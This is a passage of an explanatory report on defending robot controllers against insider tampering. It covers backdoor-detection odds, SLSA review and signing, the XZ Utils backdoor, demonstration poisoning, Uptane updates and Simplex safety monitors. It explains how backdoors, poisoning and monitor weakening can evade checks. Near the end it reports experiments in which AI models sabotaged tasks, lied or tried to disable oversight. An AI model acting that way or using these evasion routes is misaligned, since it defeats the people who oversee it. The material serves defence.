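The value of a clean result depends on how many backdoors the test catches. Suppose 1 in 100 controllers has a backdoor, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the clean ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them for robots. The chance that a controller which passes has a backdoor is then

(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.22%

or about 1 in 450. This is a worthwhile improvement on 1 in 100. A controller that fails the test has only a 7.5% chance of containing a backdoor, so most alarms would be false. Now suppose a saboteur has designed the backdoor so that the detector flags it just 10% of the time, as often as it flags a clean model. A pass then leaves the chance at 1 in 100, and the operator has learned nothing.

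The true starting figure may be much lower than 1 in 100. Reese and colleagues report that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections revealed no coordinated attacks. But the detectors could have missed well-hidden backdoors, and results from public collections are weak evidence of what an insider might do to one company's robots.

If a robot makes no dangerous movement in 1,000 independent tests, the operator can be about 95% confident that it would make one in fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar scenes. That is a good reason to trust it in ordinary work, but not in a scene that a saboteur has arranged, because the saboteur can supply a trigger that almost never occurs by chance.

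A pass also applies only to the file the testers examined. Anyone who can replace that file afterwards, on the update server or on the robot, can avoid the tests.

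## How do developers stop one person from making a change alone?

Developers can usually stop one person from changing software alone by requiring a second person's approval and then building, signing and recording the software in ways that no single employee can alter. Developers designed these safeguards for ordinary code, which a reviewer can read. The safeguards work less well for a learned controller, whose weights nobody can read, and they do little to stop two people who conspire or an executive who can rewrite the rules.

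### From an engineer's computer to a release

Suppose an engineer at a delivery-robot company wants to cut the penalty for passing close to people from 1 to 0.4. The number is in a text file, and the robots will behave differently only after the company trains a new controller and sends it to them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, 2025), an industry specification, covers most of the safeguards that would apply to the edit before it affects the robots.

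The engineer signs in with an account that nobody else uses, so the records show the right name. The account has *least access*, meaning only the access the job requires. The engineer can propose an edit to the reward file but cannot send anything to a robot. By contrast, the Beijing engineer who deleted another department's files had full administrator rights.

The company keeps its code in a version control system, which stores every past version. Engineers work on separate copies of the code, called branches, and propose merging their changes into the main branch, which the company uses for its releases. The main branch is *protected*, meaning the system rejects direct edits to it and stops anyone from erasing its history.

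A second person must then approve the merge. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people must agree to a change before it enters the protected branch, and one of them can be the person who submitted it. Their approval covers only the final version, so the engineer cannot get approval for a penalty of 0.9 and then change it to 0.4. It also covers only one destination, so a change that a colleague approved for an experimental robot needs a new review before it goes into the delivery robots' code.

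A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform, exploited the lack of a two-person review rule and added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. SLSA lists this as an attack that such a review could have caught.

Next, an automated build service fetches the approved code and turns it into a file that machines can run. It also records the code, steps and other files it used. This record, called *provenance*, identifies files by their *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. If the engineer built the release on a laptop, nobody could be sure that it matched what the reviewer had approved. The build service needs protection too. Intruders at the software company SolarWinds planted a program on the build platform that added malicious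 behaviour during each build, after any review of the source code.

The company then signs the finished file with a secret key, a step called *code signing*. Anyone who holds the whole key can sign any file, so a company can divide it among three people, for example, and require any two to take part. In the simplest scheme, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it because countless lines pass through a single point. More advanced schemes let the holders produce a signature together without assembling the key on one computer.

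If each holder is dishonest with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single holder. The improvement depends on the holders being independent. A chief executive who can order two of them to sign removes it.

Logs record all of these steps, but an administrator who can edit them could hide a change. To prevent this, each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate the hash in every later one, and the last hash will no longer match a copy the company keeps elsewhere. Write-once storage, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data, would also protect logs. Neither measure helps if the original entry was false, as when the programmer in the CERT study submitted his sabotage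 under his boss's username.

### What SLSA's levels guarantee

SLSA grades developers on two scales, one for source code and one for the build.

| Level | What the developer must do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the code under version control | Everyone can tell which version they have |
| Source 2 | Preserve the history and record who changed what | Nobody can quietly erase or disguise a past change |
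| Source 3 | Enforce the developer's own rules automatically | Nobody can skip a required test |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to each change | One person cannot change protected code alone |
| Build 1 | Record how the software was built | Catches mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | Build on a hosted service that signs the record | Tampering after the build becomes detectable |
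| Build 3 | Harden the service and keep its signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build becomes very difficult, even for insiders |

A company can reach Build 3 and still let one engineer change the source code alone. Neither Build 3 nor Source 3 includes a two-person rule, so a customer who wants assurance of one has to ask about Source 4.

Some of the protection comes from deterrence. Evading Build 2 may be technically easy, but it takes a deliberate attack, which according to SLSA should discourage employees who could lose their jobs. That is reasonable for someone tempted to cut corners, but less so for the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied, many of whom acted after losing their jobs.

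SLSA states that its levels do not address two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who is fooled by a change that looks harmless, a reviewer who approves without reading, or an organisation that sets out to produce harmful software. Adding reviewers, or using more senior ones, can make collusion harder, but SLSA warns of diminishing returns.

Exceptions to the rules create further gaps. A company might exempt documentation from review, and somebody could then disguise a program as a document. An administrator might switch off the protection on the main branch, make a change and switch the protection back on. SLSA recommends a two-person rule for administrators and a log of their actions, and it advises customers not to trust a developer's claims without such controls. At xAI, somebody bypassed the review process for Grok's instructions, but the company did not explain how.

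### How a trusted maintainer added a backdoor to XZ Utils

An attacker can also get past the safeguards by becoming one of the people who operate them. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. One volunteer had maintained it since 2009, and its online chat channel had about ten active members. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed what happened next from 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and other records.

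In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the xz project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes Tan as a diligent and effective contributor for more than two years. Other accounts, which the attackers had probably created for the purpose, pressured the maintainer. Tan gained permission to edit the project's code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023, including dull work such as handling translations. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

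The backdoor had two parts. The harmful code was in a file that looked like the test data compression projects commonly include. The script that extracted this code was not in the public repository, only in the package Tan released in early 2024. Such packages often differ a little from the repository for legitimate reasons, so the difference did not attract attention. On affected computers, the backdoor let anyone who had a particular secret key get in through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

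Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in XZ Utils partly by luck. Over several weeks, he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for checking how programs use memory was reporting errors. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor to a security mailing list on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). According to Przymus and Durieux, this was early enough to prevent widespread use of the backdoor.

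Neither code review nor a signature exposed Tan. On the day of Freund's message, another list member, Liguori, concluded in *Re* (2024) that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key and advised against trusting even its older packages. The backdoored package did come from an official maintainer, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that.

The project had no two-person rule that applied to a co-maintainer such as Tan. Such a rule would have required the volunteer to approve each of Tan's changes. An automated build from the repository would have forced Tan either to leave the script out or to put it where others could read it. These safeguards would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not impossible, since the volunteer trusted Tan and the script was deliberately hard to understand.

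It is hard to judge a change by its stated purpose. In June 2023, a little-known account contributed a feature that the backdoor later needed, and gave a small gain in speed as the reason. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether this was an honest improvement or part of the attack. A reviewer could have the same doubt about a cut in a robot's safety penalty.

A robot company has some advantages over a volunteer project. It knows its employees' real names, pays them and can take them to court. But Freund's discovery depended on a slowdown, which a backdoor in a controller's weights would not cause, because changing the values of the weights does not change how much arithmetic the robot does.

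Outsiders are also less able to check a robot company's work. Participants in a government meeting on supply-chain security, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07 (2026)*, observed that users of open-source software can base their trust on the code and the process behind it, but buyers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor. A warehouse that buys robots with closed controllers therefore has to trust the company that sells them.

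### Recording what the controller learned from

Training is the build step for a learned controller. It takes the training scripts, the reward settings, the demonstrations and any base model as inputs and produces the weights file. SLSA applies to any kind of file, so a company could have its training service sign a record that lists the hash of every input. If the engineer's penalty of 0.4 went into training, the company could use the record to identify the version of the reward file that contained it, and then find the person who approved that version.

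The data need the same protection as the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset. They also recommend that developers keep copies in several places, recalculate the hashes regularly, and log every filter or transformation. For text from the web, they suggest recording where and when each piece was collected. For a robot demonstration, the equivalent would be to note who steered the robot, on which machine and when, and who edited the recording afterwards.

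These records show where data came from but not whether the data are harmful, so somebody still has to look at the recordings. Li and colleagues' attack would take 20 poisoned recordings in a set of 500. If reviewers caught 90% of such recordings, a saboteur would have to submit about 200 to get 20 through:

20 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 200

The reviewers would reject about 180 recordings from the same person, which should raise suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a very large language model and estimate that an attacker would need to supply only 0.00029% of the training data, even with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. A small set of robot demonstrations is much easier to guard, though this advantage shrinks when a company trains on large shared collections.

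A company can test its reviewers by slipping in recordings they should reject. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for automatic filters, and it would work for people too. The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kind of bad example the tester thought of. In Phantom Transfer, a language-model experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

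Once training ends, the company can sign the weights file and the intermediate versions saved during training. This protects against swaps, in which someone replaces the approved model with a harmful one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne consider swaps a serious risk and recommend periodically checking that the model in use still has the approved hash. They also want several people to authorise each release, an independent check that the released weights are the tested ones, and a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

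Reviewers have to approve a controller's weights without being able to read them. SLSA discusses a simpler case, in which somebody alters a picture and the reviewer sees only that its data have changed. Its solution is to show the reviewer the picture. Nobody can yet do the same for a weights file, so reviewers have to rely on the training record and the test results.

SLSA rates each piece of software separately from the components it depends on. A robot maker that builds on someone else's base model could therefore document its own fine-tuning perfectly and still know nothing about how the supplier trained the base model, the stage at which Zhou and colleagues planted their behaviour.

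### Why retraining is an expensive check

A second team can check ordinary software by building it again on separate machines. If the resulting files match bit for bit, nobody tampered with either build, unless the same attack affected both. SLSA accepts this method but does not require it, because some software is hard to rebuild identically and a company may have to pay for a second, independent build system.

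Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of calculations that may finish in a different order each time. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference in the weights can make the simulated robot step differently, which changes what it learns from next, so the difference between the two runs grows.

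Two training runs can produce different hashes even when no one has tampered with either, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out tampering, and they call for research into methods that give the same result every time.

Cost is the other obstacle. A company could afford to repeat training runs as short as those in the corridor study for every important release, but repeating the full training of a VLA like π0 would cost far more.

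Banerjee and Aarne also discuss saving the state of the model after every training step, so that auditors can go back over the run, but they expect the storage to become a bottleneck. The arithmetic supports them. At 14 gigabytes for a VLA with 7 billion weights, a short fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps would produce

5,000 × 14 = 70,000 gigabytes

or 70 terabytes for the weights alone. The other quantities that they list, such as the training algorithm's internal state, would add to this.

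A company could save fewer versions of the controller during training and repeat only parts of the run. Suppose it divides a run into 100 segments and repeats five at random. The check would have a 68% chance of including a tampered segment if somebody had altered 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if they had altered one. The auditors would also have to distinguish tampering from ordinary rounding differences. Repeating the run would not reveal poisoned recordings already in the dataset, because the repeat would use the same data.

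Comparing behaviour is often more practical than comparing weights. In the corridor study, training with the penalty roughly quadrupled the minimum distance one network kept from people. A difference that large between a released controller and a retrained one would reveal a missing penalty, even if rounding had changed the individual weights. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor unless the tests included its trigger.

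### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer catches each harmful change with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and a saboteur submits ten. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

If two reviewers examine every change and each independently catches 90% of harmful ones, a harmful change gets past both only 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten harmful changes gets past both is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

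These figures are too pessimistic in one way, because the saboteur may not get ten attempts. If the company dismisses the saboteur the first time a reviewer catches a harmful change, the chance of getting one through is 10%, since the first attempt has to succeed. If colleagues excuse two rejected changes as honest mistakes and act on the third, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Keeping a record of rejected changes therefore matters almost as much as the reviews, because someone who sees all three may suspect sabotage even if the reviewers who each saw one did not.

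The figures are also too optimistic because reviewers' mistakes are not independent. If 5% of harmful changes look harmless to everybody, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten harmful changes would pass review, however many reviewers there are. Harmful changes to weights and training data probably include many that look harmless to everybody.

No one knows how often two-person review catches deliberately flawed changes to robot code. An older version of SLSA cites a researcher who submitted flawed changes to Linux, the operating system on most servers, to see whether they would be accepted. Two-person review caught most of the flaws, but not all. A robot company should expect a worse result for a weights file, because reviewers can't read it the way the Linux reviewers could read code.

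### Emergencies, small teams and people in charge

A company sometimes has to act before a second person is available. If robots start bumping into people at night, waiting until morning for a reviewer could cause injuries. One solution is to let any engineer on duty stop the robots or return them to the last approved version, but require two people to approve anything new. A malicious engineer could still halt the fleet or bring back an old version with a known flaw, but could not introduce a controller that nobody else had approved.

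Under SLSA, a company that suspends the two-person rule in an emergency can claim compliance with it only from the next properly reviewed version onwards. This makes it harder to use an emergency as cover for sabotage, provided that somebody reads the record afterwards.

Small teams may struggle to meet SLSA's highest level for source code, which requires two trusted people, because only one person at a start-up may understand the controller. A second approval from a colleague who can't judge the change would satisfy the rule but add little protection. The company could pay an outside specialist to review the few settings that matter most, such as safety penalties and speed limits. It could also still use an automated build to confirm that the robots run the code the company tested.

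These controls take time. According to SLSA, when a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main branch stays the same for only about a minute, which is too short to review the next change against it. Large companies get round this by merging approved changes in batches. Banerjee and Aarne think that many of the measures they recommend would slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They also point out that dividing work so that no team understands the whole data-filtering process limits what most insiders can do, but concentrates power in the few people who still see all of it.

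An executive can cite these drawbacks as a reason to weaken the controls. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud and other scandals as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Having one of the two reviewers report to the board or an outside body would help, because the executive, acting alone, could not remove that reviewer.

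### What AI developers say about insiders

In public statements, leading AI developers treat insiders as a real threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these statements. Under OpenAI's safety policy, safeguards need to withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. Anthropic trains deliberately misaligned models to test whether its monitoring catches them. Such tests are stronger evidence than a written policy, although they check for misbehaving models rather than misbehaving staff.

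In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give employees who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example of such an insider. Anthropic's admission suggests that a robot start-up with far less money should be cautious about claiming to be secure against insiders, though it does not mean that any disgruntled engineer could alter Anthropic's models.

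Developers have less guidance on preventing tampering than on preventing theft. According to Banerjee and Aarne, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, provides a threat model and a framework of defences for keeping model weights secret. They found no equivalent for preventing tampering that defines security levels or gives concrete advice. Restricting access to the weights helps with both problems, but a company could make its weights very hard to steal and still let one engineer retrain them without review.

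Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on insider risk to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing the details could show a malicious employee where the gaps are. The annex would include:

- how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including the ability to fine-tune a model or reach its weights
- how the company checks people before hiring them for high-risk jobs
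- security violations, whether or not anyone proved malicious intent
- which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval
- results of security tests that simulate an insider with help from a foreign state.

In robotics, a count of people with access would be especially informative because it is hard to disguise and easy to compare between companies. But because the reports would be confidential, customers and the public could not check the answers. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports' usefulness is limited by how well the regulator can assess them.

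These proposals are for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI. Banerjee and Aarne exclude models trained on much smaller budgets, which would leave out most of the robot controllers described so far. The exclusion makes more sense for national security than for the safety of people near the robot, because a small controller is less dangerous to a country than a frontier model is but can injure somebody directly.

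### When AI writes the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. People may still have reviewed that code. But the two-person rule assumes that at least two people understand each change, which is less certain when neither of them wrote it.

Under SLSA's definitions, a trusted person must be a human, so an AI system cannot be one of the two trusted people a change requires. If an engineer submits a change written by an AI system, another human has to approve it. SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", meaning an automated program, from review, but only if no single person can influence the program's identity or code. An AI coding assistant that follows one engineer's instructions arguably fails the spirit of this condition, because the engineer could use it to get a change in without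 a second person.

The number of changes is a bigger practical problem. Suppose AI doubles it while the number of reviewers stays the same, and they catch 80% of harmful changes instead of 90%. The chance that at least one of ten harmful changes gets through rises from 65% to 89%. These catch rates are invented, but reviewers with half as much time per change will probably miss more. A saboteur could also use AI to produce the long record of helpful work that Jia Tan took more than two years to build. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make such attacks simpler.

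An AI system can also review code, reading every change in full without getting tired. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report what share of known bad behaviours an AI reviewer catches and how often it raises false alarms. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss its own mistakes, and anyone who had tampered with the model could affect both jobs. Banerjee and Aarne suggest having AI systems from different developers check each other's work, which reduces this risk.

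An AI system might also be the saboteur. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with authorised access to sensitive systems poses an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human one. They note that most US government rules on insiders cover only people. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied or tried to disable oversight, and they acknowledge that models may not behave the same way outside these artificial tests.

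Human and AI insiders call for different precautions, so "indistinguishable" goes too far. Before giving a model access, a company can test that same model in thousands of staged situations that tempt it to do harm, which it cannot do with an employee. But the threat of dismissal or prison, which SLSA relies on to deter employees, may not deter a model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and blocking harmful actions. For a robot company, the most important limit would be on access. An AI system that writes training code should not also be able to approve it, sign the weights or send them to robots.

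## What limits the harm if a tampered controller reaches a robot?

To limit the harm, the robot can reject files its maker has not approved, the maker can send each update to a few robots first, and a separate safety controller can stop the robot whatever its learned controller commands. Checks on files work better against outsiders than against insiders, who may get a harmful file approved. Limits on movement work no matter who tampered with the controller, but they are hard to apply to a humanoid, which can fall on somebody if it loses power.

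### What the robot checks before it runs a file

With *secure start-up*, also called secure boot, a robot checks its own software every time it starts. The maker stores a small program and a public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each later program does the same for the one after it. The maker can extend these checks to the learned controller by having the robot calculate the hash of its weights file and load the file only if the hash matches the signed one. A technician who copied a different weights file onto a delivery robot would not have the signing key, so the robot would reject the file.

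In the Unitree takeovers, the robots ran code that arrived through their Wi-Fi set-up without validating it, IEEE Spectrum reported. Makris warned that an intruder could plant a program in the start-up routine so that it ran whenever the robot restarted. Secure start-up should catch the altered routine, but it would not stop an intruder from giving orders to a robot that is already running.

A signature proves only that somebody with the key approved the file. If a colleague approved the engineer's cut to the penalty for passing close to people, from 1 to 0.4, the new controller would have a genuine signature and every robot would accept it. Secure start-up also protects only the files the maker includes in the chain. A robot might check its weights but still read its maximum speed from a settings file that any technician can edit.

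### Uptane and the damage from one stolen key

If a single key both approves new software and decides which robots receive it, whoever steals that key controls the fleet. Uptane, a framework for sending over-the-air updates to cars, separates these powers. It builds on an older system designed to limit the damage from a break-in rather than prevent it. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues presented the framework in 2016 in *Uptane: Securing Software Updates for Automobiles*, which includes bribed operators among the threats it should partly withstand. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard.

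The Uptane specification requires two servers. The Image repository holds the approved software and signed descriptions that give each file's hash and size. The people who manage it sign with keys they keep offline, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Director repository automatically selects the version each car gets, so most of its keys have to stay online, where an intruder can reach them more easily. In the basic set-up, a car's main computer installs a file only if the signed descriptions from both servers match.

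If a robot company used this system, one employee who controlled the Director could choose among approved controllers but could not send out a new one, because the Image repository would have no signed description of it. The employee could still do some harm by combining approved files that don't work together. For example, the Booster T1's software multiplies its controller's outputs by 0.25, so pairing that controller with a settings file meant for another version could make every joint move too far.

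Each server also divides its signing among four roles:

- *Targets* signs the descriptions of the files.
- *Snapshot* signs a list of the current descriptions, so that nobody can mix old ones with new ones.
- *Timestamp* signs a short-lived statement of what is newest, which stops an attacker from hiding an update indefinitely.
- *Root* signs the list of valid keys and can replace a stolen one.

Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests requiring signatures from five of eight administrators for Root, and from three of four keys for Targets on the Image repository. If four people each held one of those Targets keys, a dishonest holder would need two accomplices to approve a file.

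Recovery is harder when an attacker has the Image repository's keys, because the attacker can then tamper with the software. Uptane's guide recommends replacing the keys, restoring the files from an offline backup and updating every vehicle by hand, perhaps at a dealership. It also recommends considering a manual update if the Director's keys are stolen. A company with 10,000 robots in customers' warehouses would have to send technicians to update each robot.

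Protection against old software can also conflict with safety in an emergency. By default, a car rejects any file with a lower release number than the one it has, so a thief with the Director's keys can't reinstall a version with a known flaw. But this also keeps an engineer on duty from quickly returning misbehaving robots to last week's controller, because giving the old file a new number requires the offline keys. The guide's preferred solution is to raise the number only when keeping older versions out is critical. The engineer could then undo an ordinary release without waiting for anyone.

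The smallest computers in a car are a weaker point because some lack the power for the full check and verify only the Director's signature, according to *ASSURED* (2018). The car's main computer still checks both servers before passing files on, so an attacker would need to control that computer as well as the Director's keys. A robot with simple processors in its joints might have the same weakness. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) says that researchers also found flaws in the framework through mathematical analysis and reported them to the Uptane Alliance.

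Uptane's specification explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the system that builds the software. SolarWinds was an attack of this kind, and according to an Uptane white paper, its tampered update reached several US government departments, including Defense and Energy. If somebody tampers with a controller before the company signs it, Uptane will deliver it to the right robots and confirm that it hasn't changed since it was signed. Dividing powers between two servers also gives little protection in a start-up where one engineer holds the keys to both.

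### Sending an update to a few robots first

Uptane recommends installing each update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. Suppose a company with 10,000 robots sends a new controller to 100 of them for a week, which gives 700 robot-days of experience. If a fault appears on average once in 100 robot-days, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99^700 = 99.9%

The trial also limits the harm, because the 100 robots in it would have about one such fault a day, compared with about 100 faults a day across the whole fleet.

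A fault that appears once in 10,000 robot-days has only a 6.8% chance of showing up in the trial. After the full release, it would happen about once a day somewhere in the fleet.

Noticing the tampering depends as much on what the company measures as on the number of robots. A missing term for personal space, as in the corridor study, should be obvious if the 100 robots record their distances from people, but may not be if they record only completed deliveries.

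A staged release won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger does not appear during the trial, so the saboteur only has to wait until every robot has the update. A date trigger is harder to build into some learned controllers. For example, the Booster T1 controller's 72 inputs do not include a clock or calendar, so the delay would have to come from the software around the model, which a reviewer could read, or from an object or command that somebody presents to the robot later.

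An insider may also know which robots get updates first or be able to shorten the trial. Choosing the 100 robots at random would make it harder for the insider to ensure that none of them encounters the trigger during the trial.

### Limits outside the learned controller

A cap on speed or force works best when a separate part of the robot, such as the motor drives or a safety controller, enforces it. The robot then stays below the cap whatever the learned controller commands. If the cap is instead a number in the learned controller's settings, anyone who can alter the controller may be able to alter the cap too.

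An emergency stop on a conventional robot cuts power to the motors through its own circuit, so it doesn't depend on the main software. But somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes two seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second will have travelled 2 metres.

Some factory arms slow down automatically instead. Mantis Robotics (2026) sells one that can move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence around it and adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something nearby. According to the company's press release, the arm has 47 built-in safety functions, all certified to "performance level d". At that level, a safety function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation.

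This figure describes faults such as broken parts. It doesn't measure how hard it is to tamper with the safety system, as Quarta and colleagues did with the ABB arm's display.

### When a simple controller takes over

A safety controller needs a rule for when to step in. The *Simplex architecture*, which engineers developed in the 1990s, provides one. In it, a complex controller does the ordinary work, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple controller can do little more than brake or hold the machine steady, but engineers can verify it. A monitor selects which of the two controls the machine.

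*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on dangerous machines and for updating controllers safely while a machine was running. An update from a company that may have a saboteur poses a similar problem, because in both cases nobody can be sure the new controller is safe.

The monitor has to act before the robot reaches a dangerous state. Call the set of acceptable states S, and call R the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot inside S. At every check, the monitor applies this rule:

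- if the complex controller's command would keep the robot inside R until the next check, allow it
- otherwise, switch to the simple controller.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a staircase at 1.0 metre per second, and S contains every state in which it has not gone over the edge. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake at constant deceleration. It travels 0.10 metres before braking starts and 0.15 metres while braking, since its average speed during braking is half its starting speed. At 0.05 metres from the edge, the robot is still in S but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore switch when the robot is at least 0.25 metres away.

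The complex controller can be almost anything, even a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. When a crash is imminent, its safety controller takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

Engineers usually certify the monitor and the simple backup controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. Certifying the backup is difficult if it has to do something complicated. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. The backup generates a short sequence of commands, and the monitor calculates whether following it would be safe. If a new sequence fails the check,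 the machine continues with the last one that passed. They proved that this method is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft with neural-network controllers that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Like any such proof, theirs depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

Designers also have to decide whether the complex controller gets control back after an intervention. In the original Simplex design it did not, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That paper's own version returns control and retrains the neural network to make it safer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a switch back once the robot is safe and stable. Returning control is sensible if the controller fails by accident, but it gives a tampered one repeated chances to cause harm. A company could return control after one intervention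 but require a person to inspect the robot after several.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still not feasible. In its design, test results help set the thresholds at which the monitor acts, so an insider who could falsify those results might weaken the monitor without touching its code. The monitor also needs trustworthy sensors. If it relies on the same camera model as the learned controller, a backdoor in that model could prevent both from detecting a person.

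### How much space a person needs

The staircase calculation also works for a person, except that a person moves. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1.0, with the same reaction and braking times. The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds:

- person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres
- robot while reacting: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- robot while braking: 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 metres.

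The safety controller must start to act when the robot and the person are at least 0.89 metres apart. Engineers then add margins for sensor errors and outstretched arms. If the robot is moving at half that speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.49 metres, so slowing down early can avoid a full stop.

This calculation does not use the learned controller's weights, so a backdoor in them would not change the result. But an insider could change the numbers it does use. If the assumed walking speed were lowered from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second, the safety controller would not begin to stop the robot until the gap was 0.57 metres, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would reach the robot while it was still moving at more than half its original speed. These settings need the same approvals and signatures as the learned controller, preferably from different people.

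Honest employees may also want to shorten the distance. Even with the personal-space term, the first network in the corridor study came within 0.67 metres of people on average. If the robot had the speeds and stopping times above, a safety controller that enforced 0.89 metres would keep interrupting it in a crowded corridor, even without tampering.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply stop

A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, so cutting the power to its motors can make it fall, whereas a wheeled robot usually stays upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted someone to press the stop button.

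Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Take one that weighs 80 kilograms, and suppose its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres when it falls. The fall releases about

80 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 627 joules

The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has ½ × 80 × 1² = 40 joules of kinetic energy. The fall involves roughly 16 times as much, and a cap on walking speed would not reduce it. Makers told Mint they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few of these robots work close to people yet.

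A safer stop keeps the motors running until the robot has reached a stable posture. The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling over. That description is not a published test result. This kind of stop also depends on working motors and on software, which an intruder who controlled the robot's computer could disable unless it ran on separate hardware.

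The Simplex approach is harder to use for the same reason. A backup controller for a wheeled robot can just brake, but one for a humanoid may have to make the robot take a step, bend its knees or lower itself to the floor. If the maker trains a second model to do this, somebody could tamper with that model's weights too.

Keeping a robot 0.89 metres from everyone would also prevent it from doing tasks such as handing somebody a cup. Melonee Wise, a robotics executive, told Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding things, whereas a humanoid is valuable because it touches things.

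Companies are developing safety systems that use more than distance data. Fort Robotics combines data from a humanoid's own sensors with data from devices mounted in the workspace, including a person's position and pose. Nvidia has announced a system in which a "safety brain" frequently exchanges information with the robot's main computer. Such a system could tell a handshake from a collision, but a tampered controller might use any connection between the two to mislead the safety system. External sensors that report only to the safety system would avoid some of this risk.

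### A dispute over humanoid standards

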